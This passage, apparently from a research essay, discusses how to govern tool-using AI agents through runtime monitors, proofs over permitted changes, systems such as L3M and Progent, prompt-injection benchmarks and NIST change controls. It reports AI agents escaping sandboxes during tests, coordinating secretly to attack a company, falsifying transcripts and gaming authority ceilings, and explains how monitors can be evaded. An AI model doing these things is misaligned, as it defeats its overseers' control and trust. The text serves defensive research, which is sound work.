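Some researchers would put most of the effort into checking actions as they happen. Oswal and Cadeddu argue that governing agents is a runtime problem because an agent chooses its actions and their details as it works. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) likewise argues that a component outside the model should make the final decision on every tool call. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) adds that the state that authorization depends on keeps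 changing, so the system must evaluate its policies repeatedly and can't rely on a complete list of possible action sequences.

These arguments are persuasive for individual calls. A check at the time of the action can use the exact recipient of a payment and the latest revocations, whereas a formal model has to group recipients into classes and may be a week old. If the company can fully check a condition just before an action, it gains little from also predicting the answer.

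The test runner shows why this isn't always possible. As in Zhang and Zhang's example of an unreported network tool, the monitor would allow every test, because its description of the tool is outdated and the request doesn't mention an upload. Oswal and Cadeddu recognize that identity, authorization and record-keeping could all work perfectly for an agent even if someone had replaced one of its dependencies with a compromised version the day before. They therefore include a separate check of the agent's components, but they have not yet connected it to their running system.

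Checking each action also can't establish in advance that a permitted sequence of actions is safe, or that an agent will be able to finish its task. According to Dantas and colleagues, current runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short sequences. A monitor can enforce a rule about a longer sequence if it records the right history, but someone has to work out which facts to record, and a model checker can reveal a missing fact.

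Even systems that check actions at runtime make some decisions earlier. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) separates policies that depend only on the agent's description, such as whether it has a named owner and a stated purpose, from those that depend on its past actions or its proposed next action. The system can save time by evaluating the first group once, before the task starts. If the description changes, those results can go out of date, just as a proof can.

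Runtime checks are most valuable when they reduce the number of assumptions a proof needs, as the firewall around the test machines does. But they can interrupt useful work. Oswal and Cadeddu acknowledge that their system delays each request and refuses all actions when the monitor is unavailable.

Checking each action may be enough for an agent whose permissions allow little harm. For the build agent, it seems worth suspending the relevant actions until it is clear what a new tool does.

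## Can one proof cover all permitted changes in advance?

If the build agent's tools changed every day, it would spend much of its time suspended for checks. The company could instead decide beforehand which changes to allow and prove once that no sequence of them can break a property. After that, it would only have to confirm that each change is one it allowed.

Such a proof has three parts:

1. **Define the allowed changes.** Each entry states what may change and under which conditions.
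2. **Check the start.** The property holds for the system as it is now.
3. **Check every kind of step.** If the property holds before an allowed change or an ordinary action by an agent, it also holds afterwards.

It follows by induction that the property holds after any number of allowed changes and actions, in any order.

Suppose the company allows three changes: starting a test subagent, withdrawing a permission, and updating the test runner. Withdrawing a permission must remove it from the build agent and any running subagent in one indivisible step, or P3 (no child holds more than its parent) would briefly be false. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) takes a similar approach. If a grant's status changes partway through, the system updates its whole record at once, and the proof restarts from the new state.

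P2 (the signing key never leaves the company network) is harder. Updating the runner doesn't itself leak the key, so *leaked* is still false afterwards, but the next test might upload the key. The company therefore has to prove a stronger condition, such as "nothing that can receive the key has a route out of the network". No runner update can break this condition if the firewall described earlier is in place. Runner updates can't be on the list without that firewall, because one could break the condition.

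The third part of the proof also addresses compositional drift, the danger from combined changes. In Zhang and Zhang's example, the proof has to cover the configuration edit in every state that satisfies the condition, including one where the new software library is already installed. It fails there because the edit opens a route to the network, so the company learns about the danger before making either change. But this works only if the model represents libraries and configurations in enough detail.

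### The non-amplification theorem

Zhang and Zhang use the same kind of proof for an agent whose model, memory and tools may all change. A grant sets a fixed effect ceiling *B*, and the monitor keeps the agent's active authority *Pₜ* within it. Their non-amplification theorem states that, under certain premises, every protected effect falls within a user-issued ceiling.

Let Req(*a*) be the effects that the monitor believes action *a* could have, and let Eff(*S*, *a*) be the effects it really has when the system is in state *S*. For any action the monitor allows at time *t*:

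`Eff(Sₜ, aₜ) ⊆ Req(aₜ) ⊆ Pₜ ⊆ B`

The proof takes these relations in order:

1. The real effects are among those the monitor considered. This is a premise.
2. The effects the monitor considered are within the active authority, because the monitor would otherwise have refused the action.
3. The active authority is within the ceiling, because the monitor removes anything above it.

Every protected effect comes from an action that the monitor allowed, so this reasoning covers all of them. For a subagent, the attenuation proof given earlier leads back through its parents to a user's grant. The ceiling *B* has no *t* because it is fixed throughout the grant. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent reached its current state, so it needs no list of possible new memories or tools.

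Each of the four main premises is necessary:

| Premise | What could happen without it |
|---|---|
| Complete mediation | The build agent opens a network connection from a command line, and no request reaches the monitor |
| A sound bound on effects | The monitor allows a test, and the test runner also uploads its log |
| Attenuation | The build agent can't publish software but starts a subagent that can |
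| A monitor outside the agent's control | The build agent adds publishing to its own ceiling, and later checks use the altered ceiling |

The bound on effects is probably the hardest premise to satisfy. Zhang and Zhang's earlier example of an unreported network tool meets all the other premises, but its effects exceed the ceiling. To avoid underestimating effects, the monitor could treat every test as a possible upload unless a firewall rules that out. It would then block those tests for any agent without permission to upload data, even though many of them are harmless.

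The full version of the theorem also requires the monitor to allow an action only if a single grant covers it. Suppose one grant allows deleting test data and another allows reading the main version of the code. A monitor that combined the type of action from the first grant with the resource from the second would let the agent delete the main version.

Even when every premise holds, the theorem doesn't establish P2 if the ceiling allows both reading the key and sending messages outside the company, because a permitted message could contain the key. Zhang and Zhang say that preventing this requires information-flow labels as well. They also have no general method for choosing a ceiling low enough to give a strong guarantee but high enough to avoid interrupting useful work.

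### What a good record can earn

A company may want to give an agent more authority as it proves reliable. Suppose the build agent's ceiling includes running tests, writing to the branch and merging code, but it starts with permission only to run tests. After 100 successful test runs, it may write to the branch, and after a person signs a review of its work, it may merge.

An attacker who controls the agent can produce 100 successful test runs. A guarantee that holds under attack must therefore treat the agent as able to write to the branch from the first day. A good record may show that the agent makes few mistakes, but not that it will resist a planted instruction.

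If good performance could raise the ceiling on an agent's authority, the agent could help extend its own limits. With a fixed ceiling, a misleading performance record can at most activate authority the user has already accepted. The company can therefore use imperfect evidence, such as test results or past error rates, to decide how much of that authority to activate.

The signed review can support a stronger guarantee because the agent can't produce it. The agent can't merge until someone signs, provided there is no other way to get permission to merge. If the company also accepted passing tests from the branch as evidence, the agent could get permission to write to the branch, add trivial tests and use them to qualify for merging. Zhang and Zhang therefore define a bound that includes everything an agent might gain by using its current authority to earn more. They prove that this bound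 can be tighter than the ceiling if every route to some of the authority requires evidence the agent can't produce.

Some schemes for gradually increasing an agent's autonomy remove the last limit once the agent has performed well enough. If the agent can produce all the evidence itself, the scheme guarantees no more than its final stage does. Taking back unused permissions can reduce the damage from ordinary mistakes, but it doesn't improve the guarantee, because the agent can earn them again.

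### When other people can change the policy

The ceiling theorem relies on a monitor and ceiling that the agent can't alter, but a company that works with others may not control every policy that affects access. Li, Mitchell and Winsborough (2005), in *Beyond Proof-of-compliance*, studied this problem in trust management, a form of access control in which several parties write policy statements and can delegate decisions to one another. Their "security analysis" is a way to check what remains true whatever changes the other parties make, and what could become true through those changes.

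The analysis starts from the current policy and a restriction rule. For each role, the rule specifies whether other parties may add statements that define its members and whether they may remove such statements. In the main example, managers have access to a resource and may share it with employees. Alice is a manager and has shared her access with Bob, a programmer. The company may hire more managers and programmers, but nobody may remove Alice as a manager.

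| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could Eve, who is not an employee now, ever get access? | Yes, if the company hires her as a manager |
| Will Alice always have access? | Yes |
| Will access always be limited to Alice and Bob? | No, because a new manager would also have it |
| Will everyone with access always be an employee? | Yes |

The questions about particular people take little computation to answer because, in this policy language, adding a statement never removes anyone's access. To find out who will always have access, the analysis removes every statement that others may remove and calculates access once. To find out who could ever have access, it assumes that every role open to additions contains everyone, including a stand-in for people not yet known. Each calculation takes time at most proportional to the cube of the policy's size, even though there are infinitely many possible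 future policies.

Whether everyone with access will always be an employee is a containment question, which asks whether one group always stays inside another. Neither calculation can settle it in general. Adding a statement could give access to an outsider, and removing one could end someone's status as an employee but leave their access in place. The cost depends on what the policy language can express:

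| What policy statements can do | Cost of a containment question |
|---|---|
| Name members of a role or include another role | Polynomial time |
| Also require membership of two roles at once | coNP-complete |
| Instead let a role's members choose who joins another role | PSPACE-complete |
| Do all of these | Within coNEXP, with the exact cost unknown |

If a question is coNP-complete, a counterexample is easy to check but probably hard to find or rule out. For the question in the last row, the smallest counterexample may be exponentially larger than the policy. Jha, Li and colleagues found in *Towards Formal Verification of Role-Based Access Control Policies* that similar questions about role-based policies are also PSPACE-complete in general.

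Containment questions are often more useful than the ones that take little computation to answer, because a company can't list everyone it will ever hire. The policy in the example belongs to the class that takes the most computation to check, but Li and colleagues say that a simpler method can still prove its containment properties. The heavy computation is for the worst case, so it doesn't rule out checking many real policies.

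With the same method, a company that lets a contractor's agents run tests could do one analysis covering every agent the contractor might add later. It would repeat the analysis only before changing the roles it had treated as fixed. However, the restriction rule can't depend on the current policy. For example, the rule couldn't let the contractor add agents only while the contractor belongs to an approved group.

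### L3M's proofs about a working runtime

In *L3M*, Eisenach, George and colleagues (2026) describe an agent runtime from Amazon that applies these ideas in working software. They wrote it in Lean, which is both a proof assistant and a programming language, so they can prove theorems about checks in the code that runs.

Each agent has a grant that it can't edit. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each kind of authority in the grant, such as access to certain folders or websites. Every operation that reaches files, the network or other outside resources needs the matching token. A tool written to bypass this rule will not compile.

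Agents can write new tools. Each tool is a Lean program that declares the kinds of effect it may have, and L3M offers it to the agent only if the agent's tokens cover those effects. The build agent could add a tool that finds unfinished tasks in the repository, but not one that uploads logs unless it already had permission to use the network. The design therefore allows this kind of change in advance, without a new permission or proof for each tool.

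Lean has checked several theorems that support this design, each with a limited scope:

| What the theorem establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| A child's grant is within its parent's when the child starts | Someone may change the grant later |
| A descendant's grant stays within the root agent's, plus each ancestor's own branches and mail access | Changes that a person makes to grants later |
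| No agent can issue a grant to itself | Direct edits to the records by an agent with an unrestricted shell |
| L3M creates tokens only for authority in the grant | Whether code could forge a token, which a separate build check is meant to prevent |
| A parent can't lend its children more model calls than it has | Anything beyond a single batch of loans |
| An accepted tool directly uses only approved building blocks | Whether a malicious tool could escape in some other way |

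The theorem about descendants needs its exception for branches and mail. A child may receive access to its parent's own branches, which the parent's stored grant doesn't list. The simpler claim that every descendant stays within the root's stored grant is therefore false, and Eisenach and colleagues give a counterexample.

P3 would not always hold in L3M. After a subagent starts, its grandparent can give it more authority, and L3M checks the new grant against the grandparent's authority but not the parent's. The subagent could then hold more authority than its parent. To keep P3, the company would need another rule for such grants.

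The theorems assume that other components work correctly, including Lean's kernel and compiler, six small files of C code, Linux and the version-control program Git. People also have to choose sensible grants, because L3M doesn't prevent someone from giving one agent both private source code and unrestricted network access.

Eisenach and colleagues don't claim to have proved that a whole session is safe. Their theorems cover separate checks, and they argue informally that the checks work together. They also have no proof that a malicious program can't affect the computer while L3M loads it. The "wild" permission gives an agent a shell with no sandbox, and if the call passed review, the agent could use that shell to change its own grant. L3M doesn't guarantee secrecy either, because an agent that can read a key could copy it into a file it is allowed to send elsewhere. The theorems therefore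 don't establish P2.

The evaluation measured how much useful work agents could do under these limits, but not how well L3M resisted attacks. It used 37 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, with three attempts at each. All the agents ran on Claude Opus 5, and the comparison system was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

| System | Tasks solved in at least one of three attempts |
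|---|---|
| Claude Code with permission checks turned off | 59.5% |
| L3M with a shell and no review | 41.7% |
| L3M without a shell | 27.0% |
| L3M without a shell or self-written tools | 24.3% |

L3M had about a third fewer successes without the shell. The gap between L3M with a shell and Claude Code is harder to interpret, because nobody had yet tuned L3M's prompts and tools for performance. Self-written tools made a difference of only one task out of 37, so we can't conclude much about their value from this test. Having a second model review shell calls increased the number of model calls per attempt by about 85% and had no clear effect on success.

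### Comparison with checking each change

A proof in advance moves most of the work to the beginning. The company has to describe the allowed changes and find a condition that all of them preserve, which may take an expert much longer than checking one version of the system. After that, each allowed change takes little work. The repeat-check procedure described earlier needs less preparation, but someone has to update the model and run the checks after each change.

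Repeated checks are more flexible than a proof in advance because they can approve an unusual change that is safe in the current system, even if it would be unsafe in another state. A proof in advance has to cover every state that satisfies its condition, so it may exclude that change. It also depends on classifying each change correctly. If someone records a new network service as a minor tool update, the proof doesn't apply, although the company may believe it does.

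Some systems also check each operation as it happens. *Agent libOS* (2026), which Eisenach and colleagues consider the closest system to L3M, checks each request against the agent's identity, capabilities, remaining budget and any ceiling for the task. A proof written in advance can show that these checks keep the agent within its limits after any permitted change, provided the checks work as the proof assumes.

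Adding an entry to the list of allowed changes requires more proof, but not always a completely new one. If everything else stays the same, the company only has to prove that the new kind of change preserves the existing condition, because the proofs for the old entries still hold. If the new entry requires a different condition, the company must check the starting state and every kind of step again. Removing an entry can't break a safety property, for the same reason that removing any other step from the model can't.

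A change to the monitor is more serious because the proof relies on the monitor to enforce its rules. Even after an authorized update, the company has to show again that the monitor checks every protected action and never underestimates the action's effects.

The same applies to services that the monitor depends on. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) uses Lean to check an inductive proof about approvals for agents' actions. The proof assumes that whoever issues approvals is honest, and it doesn't show that the approval service records them correctly. If a company replaced that service with a faulty one, Lean would still accept the proof, but its conclusion might no longer hold for the company's agents.

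An agent that can edit its own runtime could also change what the proof establishes. In L3M, an edit that breaks a theorem stops the program from compiling, but an edit that weakens the theorem may still compile. Eisenach and colleagues therefore recommend that someone other than the agent control the theorem statements, the assumptions and the tests used to judge changes.

For the software company, a proof in advance seems most useful for frequent changes with clear limits, such as starting test subagents or updating a runner behind the firewall. It would still make sense to check rarer changes individually, such as moving the build agent's model to an outside provider or connecting the build agent to the web agent.

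## Does a proof about the model hold for the running system?

A proof about permitted changes concerns a model of the company's agents, but a leak would happen on real machines. The result carries over only if the model includes everything relevant that the machines can do. Let α(*s*) be the model state that describes the real state *s*. An invariant that holds in the model also holds in the running system under three conditions:

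1. **Start.** The model's starting state describes the system as it really starts.
2. **Steps.** Whenever the real system moves from *s* to *s*′, either the model has a transition from α(*s*) to α(*s*′), or the two are the same model state.
3. **Meaning.** The facts in the model are accurate. If *leaked* is false in α(*s*), the signing key has not left the network in *s*.

By induction, every state the real system reaches therefore corresponds to a state the checker has already covered. Extra steps in the model can only cause false alarms, but a missing step can hide a violation. Liveness properties need further conditions, because the real system might crash at a point where the model continues.

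| Gap | Example at the company | Property that fails unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| An action bypasses the monitor | The build agent merges code from a command line, without using the merge tool | P1 |
| An effect is larger than its description | The repository emails every merged change, including any key it contains, to an outside mailing list | P2 |
| A channel is missing from the model | The build agent and the web agent share a software cache that both can write to | P2 |
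| The configuration differs from the one checked | Someone moves the test machines to a network without the firewall | P2 |

The checker would still pass the property in all four cases, because it searches only the model. Two premises of the non-amplification theorem, complete mediation and a sound bound on effects, would rule out the command-line merge and the mailing list.

### Progent's guarantee and its results

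Progent is a reference monitor for tool calls. In *Progent*, Shi, He and colleagues (2025) prove a guarantee about the monitor and measure how well it works. The figures here come from their 2026 revision.

A Progent policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool, depending on the arguments. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has sent by email:

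1. A language model reads the request and writes a first policy, which allows only a search for Alice's email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack account. The language model proposes allowing the necessary tools. A constraint solver finds that the new policy allows more than the old one, so the change needs approval.
3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the language model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This narrows the policy, so Progent applies it automatically.
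4. One of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the language model falls for it and proposes allowing this, the solver detects the expansion, and the approver can refuse.

Progent applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*), where *P* is the current policy and *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls it allows. The set of allowed calls therefore can't grow without approval, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

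They tested Progent on AgentDojo and on Agent Security Bench (ASB), which covers ten kinds of agent. The agents ran on GPT-4o.

| Setting | Successful attacks, AgentDojo | Successful attacks, ASB |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% | 70.3% |
| First policy only, with no updates | 2.5% | |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% | 3.9% |
| A careful person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% | |

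The 1.0% does not measure the guarantee, because monotonic confinement limits only changes that nobody approves, and Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The result does suggest that task-specific rules help even when the approval step blocks nothing. The agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent. Shi and colleagues don't report how much time or money the extra language-model calls add.

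All the gaps in the earlier table can still occur under the guarantee. It covers tool calls, so a tool that does more than its description says keeps its permission. It limits later policies to what the first one allowed, but a language model writes the first one and may make it too broad. Users can run Progent as a proxy without changing the agent's code, but calls to tools built into the agent bypass the proxy. Developers can cover these tools by adding a few lines of code.

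One program checks tool calls against the policy, and another, the solver, compares policies. The proof by Shi and colleagues assumes that both programs interpret policies the same way. If they interpreted a text pattern differently, the solver could mistake a change that expands permissions for one that narrows them. Shi and colleagues report no such error.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that hostile tool results could cause an update to loosen the rules. It appears to be discussing an earlier version of Progent. The solver now detects such loosening, but someone still has to refuse it.

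### CaMeL and attacks that adapt

A defence can stop a fixed list of attacks and still fail against an attacker who adjusts to it. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models with adaptive attacks. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on AgentDojo tasks with GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Approach | Fixed attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
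| ProtectAI | Filters suspicious text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Filters suspicious text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts tool calls, partly through a language model's judgment | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Adaptive attacks succeeded against Progent 7.7% of the time, no more often than the fixed ones. This is higher than the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues found, but they used a different model and different attacks. Progent reduced task success by up to 7 percentage points. DRIFT reduced it by 18 points on GPT-4o-mini and by about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.

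CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that writes the plan, was the most effective defence overall. It also tracks where each value came from, so rewording a planted instruction doesn't help an attacker if the policies are correct. However, CaMeL caused the largest loss of task success on four of the five models. Shi and colleagues add that it requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent fits between an existing agent and its tools.

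Part of the difficulty is that users often leave decisions to outside text. Ma and colleagues grouped tasks by how much the user had specified. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43.3% of cases when the user gave the action and all its details, 63.9% when the agent had to look up some details, and 87.5% when the user asked for something like "do everything on my to-do list". Progent and DRIFT kept the attack success rate at or below 11% in every group, often because their policies for open-ended tasks allowed only tools that read data. An agent limited to those tools probably can't finish many of the open-ended tasks.

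These results support putting enforcement outside the model, but they come from benchmark tasks with known tools. They don't show how often a company's own tools have effects that the policy's author overlooked.

### What an approval means

In the company's model, *approved* means that a person examined the change and accepted it. The running system records only that someone clicked a button. If reviewers click without reading the change, the condition on meaning fails even though every component works correctly.

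NIST compares consent fatigue to a known login attack, in which an attacker sends repeated confirmation prompts until the account's owner accepts one. It also describes a risk with elicitation, an MCP feature that can be used to ask the user for more input during a task, including a password that would let the agent impersonate the user. MCP's documentation warns against using elicitation for sensitive information. One remedy under development is a "flight plan" of approved actions, which could reduce the number of interruptions.

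Progent reduces the number of requests differently, by asking for approval only when a policy update expands permissions. In the AgentDojo tests, 6% of updates did so, which means 200 updates would produce about 12 requests. Each decision can still be hard. Many of the attacks that succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and Shi and colleagues believe that people would also find them hard to recognize. The 0% result for human review assumes that the user knows which permissions are dangerous and rejects them.

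The company could measure how reliable its approvals are by occasionally submitting harmless changes that reviewers should reject. If reviewers approve three out of ten, P1 may still hold as written, but it offers much less protection than the company expects.

### Sandboxes and the incidents of 2026

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits what any program inside it can reach. NIST suggests running local agents in one, such as a tightly controlled container. This helps with actions that bypass the monitor, because a command has no route to the outside even if it never passes through the agent's tools. A sandbox doesn't need to recognize hostile text or interrupt a person. But agents usually have to install software and return results, and each opening this requires is a channel that the model must include.

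In July 2026, incidents at two AI companies revealed false assumptions about such boundaries. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. The tests relied on the environment being cut off from the internet, but an outside tester's environment was misconfigured. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions. The network was set up as intended, so the false assumption was that the model would stay within its task.

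At OpenAI, the false assumption was that agents running separately could not communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The agents shared a software-installation service that was not designed to keep users apart. According to Shivam, in *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate*, OpenAI had rebuilt this service in early July after earlier misuse, but agents were communicating through it again by 8 July. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

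Anthropic paused outside security tests of its unreleased models for several weeks. As CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports, it resumed them after adding a classifier that watches for attempts to escape. The classifier can block an action before the tool call runs, end the task and alert a person. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists further changes:

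- Anthropic moved high-risk internal tests to stronger isolation, and it has unreleased models try to escape so that staff can fix the weaknesses they find.
- It now blocks outgoing traffic by default on its computing clusters.
- Outside testers must use hardened sandboxes without internet access, monitor tests continuously, and confirm whether each task is possible.

Blocking traffic by default supports a formal claim better than the classifier does, because a correctly configured block works whatever the model tries, while a classifier can miss an attempt. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misbehavior this severe, and it added a test with a deliberately misconfigured task that has no permitted solution.

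There is less independent evidence about OpenAI's changes. ITPro notes that OpenAI published plans to improve security, but Wijk and colleagues did not assess them, so their investigation doesn't show whether the channel is closed.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI companies can no longer guarantee containment with current systems, and that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents. In late November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to develop more protections. Chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay could be extended if progress was unsatisfactory by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

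### Tests generated from the model

Conformance testing compares what a system does with what its model predicts. For the software company, each test has three steps:

1. The tester picks one of the model's 16 states and finds the shortest run that leads there.
2. The tester puts a copy of the real system into that state, with a simple script in place of the language model.
3. The script requests an action, and the tester compares the response and its effects with the model's prediction.

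For merging, this gives 16 tests. The monitor should allow the merge in the eight states where *approved* is true and refuse it in the other eight. Each test needs at most four steps of preparation. The access matrix gives more tests, because 14 of its 24 cells are empty and the system should refuse access for each of them. For example, a script running as the test subagent should fail to read the signing key. A script is more useful than an agent for these tests, because a language model might never attempt the forbidden action.

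The tester also has to check more than the response. When the script runs a test, the test runner may return the right answer and also upload a log, so the tester should record all network traffic from the machine.

The same method could find the possible mismatch in Progent. A tester could generate thousands of tool calls and, for each one, compare whether the program that checks calls and the solver's formula both allow it under a given policy. Any disagreement would mean that one of them represents the policy incorrectly.

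Tests generated from a model can't reveal a channel that the model leaves out. If nobody has listed the shared software cache, no test will check whether the build agent can use it to send text to the web agent. Someone has to search the real system for such channels, as Anthropic does when it asks models to escape. A search that finds nothing is only weak evidence that no such channel exists, for the reason Anderson gave about tiger teams.

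### Logs, start-up checks and trusted components

A company can also replay its logs through the model. The checker begins in the starting state, reads each logged event, and looks for a transition that matches it:

| Time | Logged event | Result in the model |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Web text reaches the build agent | *web* becomes true |
| 10:05 | A person approves the branch | *approved* becomes true |
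| 10:07 | The build agent writes to the branch | *approved* becomes false |
| 10:08 | The build agent merges the branch | No matching transition |

The mismatch at 10:08 shows that the monitor failed to cancel the approval when the branch changed. An unexpected connection from a test machine would also have no match in the model. The cause might be a fault in the system or an omission from the model, but either way the company should suspend the affected actions, because the proof no longer applies to the running system.

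The logs must come from components that the agent can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. A firewall's record of connections is therefore better evidence than an agent's account of its own actions. The volume of logs can also be a problem. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them, although those agents were often unreliable. Software can match structured events to a model much more easily than it can interpret a transcript, but it will miss anything that nobody logged.

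Start-up checks look for a wrong configuration before an agent begins work. The simplest compares hashes of the policies, monitor and firewall rules with those recorded with the proof. A stronger check tries the forbidden actions. A test machine attempts to connect to an outside address, and a script requests a merge without approval. If either attempt succeeds, the agents don't start.

These attempts can reveal problems that hashes miss, such as a correct firewall file that nobody has loaded. In Anthropic's case, an attempted connection might have exposed the misconfiguration if it was already present when the tests began. Configurations can change later, so a long-running system needs to repeat the check.

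The company can also reduce the number of components it has to trust. For P2, the firewall around the test machines removes the test runner and its libraries from the trusted computing base. Similarly, when Progent's solver checks policy updates, monotonic confinement doesn't depend on the language model's judgment, although the solver and the program that checks tool calls still have to work correctly.

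### Whether proofs give false assurance

Some critics argue that formal proofs make agents seem safer than they are. Dantas and colleagues describe weaknesses at each stage: the written property may not mean what its author intended, the model may be inaccurate, and a monitor may block individual actions without making the whole task safe. A manager who hears that "P2 is proved" may ask fewer questions than one who hears that an engineer thinks the key is safe. The evidence for these methods is also thin. Dantas and colleagues give seven of the nine main claims in their survey the lowest rating for certainty, which means further studies are likely to produce substantially different figures.

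Defenders of formal methods can reply that informal claims depend on the same assumptions but rarely list them. A statement such as "the agents are isolated" doesn't specify which services they share. A formal model has to list every channel between agents, and an engineer can compare that list with the real system. An engineer making that comparison might have asked whether OpenAI's software-installation service let agents communicate.

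This reply is only partly convincing, because whoever wrote the model might have overlooked the same service. Writing assumptions down helps when someone also examines the running system for things the list omits. The objection seems right about a proof that a company reports without its assumptions, but it is much weaker if each assumption comes with a test:

| Assumption behind P2 | Test | When to repeat it |
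|---|---|---|
| Test machines can't reach the internet | Attempt a connection from each machine | At start-up and regularly during runs |
| The web agent accepts queries only from the user | Send it a query as the build agent and expect a refusal | After any change to the agents' connections |
| The build agent and the web agent share no service that both can write to | Compare the services actually running with those in the model | Whenever someone adds or changes a service |
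| The user never pastes the key into a query | Scan each query for the key | At every query |

The scan in the last row won't detect a key that someone has encoded or split across several queries. The company would have to accept that risk or move the key into a signing service.

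## Who already requires a new check after a change?

The software company can choose when to repeat the tests behind its proofs, but a US federal agency running the same three agents would have less choice, because government security rules already require it to examine changes to its computer systems. In the European Union, the AI Act will require a new assessment after certain changes to high-risk AI systems. Guidance specific to AI agents is newer and mostly voluntary.

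### US federal security controls

NIST's SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security and privacy controls that federal agencies have to apply to most of their information systems. Many private companies adopt it by choice. Control CM-4 and its two additions deal with the effects of changes:

| Control | What the organization must do | Where it applies by default |
|---|---|---|
| CM-4 | Analyse how a change might affect security and privacy before making it | All systems |
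| CM-4(1) | Analyse the change in a separate test environment first | High-impact systems |
| CM-4(2) | Verify afterwards that the affected controls are in place, work as intended and achieve the desired outcome | Moderate- and high-impact systems |

The impact level depends on how much harm a security failure could do. Before installing the new test runner that uploads its logs, an agency would have to look for the upload. On a moderate-impact system, it would then have to confirm that the firewall and other affected controls still work. This resembles the company's own routine for handling changes, but CM-4 does not specify how thorough the analysis must be. An analyst who read the runner's documentation and missed the upload could still have followed the procedure.

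CM-4 also works only if the organization knows about a change in advance, so it can't cover a vendor's unannounced change to a remote service. An agent that saves a new standing rule in its memory creates a similar problem. An agency would have to decide for itself whether saved memories count as changes to the system.

A second NIST document, SP 800-37, covers the decision to let a system operate. A senior government official, called the authorizing official, accepts the remaining risk and signs an authorization. A "significant change" can lead to a new authorization. SP 800-37 defines this as a change likely to have a substantive effect on the system's security or privacy, such as a new application, a change to network services or a change to the security controls. The new runner would probably qualify because it opens a connection to an outside service, but renaming "run tests" would not.

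SP 800-37 tells organizations to focus reauthorization on the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results where possible. Incremental model checking follows the same principle, but under SP 800-37 people judge which results a change affects.

Requiring a named person to accept the risk seems especially useful for agents. Dykstra (2026) points out in *Accountable partial understanding* that a colleague who signs off on a change can be questioned and held responsible, while an agent's "approval" makes nobody responsible unless the organization has arranged for it. Dykstra also observes that meetings, sign-offs and audits developed to match the pace of human work. No official can examine every change to the build agent, so the agency has to decide beforehand which kinds of change are significant.

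### NIST's questions and tenets for agents

NIST is still working out how authorization should follow changes in an agent. In the draft concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (February 2026) asked whether authorization policies can adapt when an agent's context changes, such as when it gains new tools and resources. Somebody then has to determine how sensitive the data becomes when the agent combines it, and whether the user may see the combined answer.

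Suppose the build agent gained access to a list of unfixed bugs and a list of the features each customer uses. Some employees are allowed to read both lists. An answer that combined them could reveal which customers an attacker could harm, so permission to read both may not be enough to justify showing the answer.

Booth and colleagues also asked how to apply least privilege to an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, and how to handle delegation when an agent acts for someone. One standard they are considering, Next Generation Access Control, represents policies as a graph and lets an event, which could include an agent gaining a tool, trigger a policy update. Their planned project focuses on agents inside organizations, including those that develop and deploy software, and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. They invited comments until 2 April, and the paper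 imposes no requirements.

More than 600 responses followed, and NIST used them to write the ten principles in Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, a blog post of 27 October. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, several of the tenets bear on delegation. Every agent should have its own identity, separate from the people it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Preventing a confused deputy takes a combination of four things:

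- controlled delegation
- least privilege
- a separation between what policy permits and what the agent decides to try
- deterministic access decisions, so that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer

The tenets most relevant to change are that access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and that people should be involved when the stakes rise. Someone has to renew temporary access when it expires, but a change to the test runner before then would not trigger a renewal.

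According to Biometric Update, NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every tenet. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. It expects organizations to apply the tenets according to the risk of what their agents do, so the tenets are a design target and do not require an agent to pass a test after each change.

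### The NSA's joint guidance

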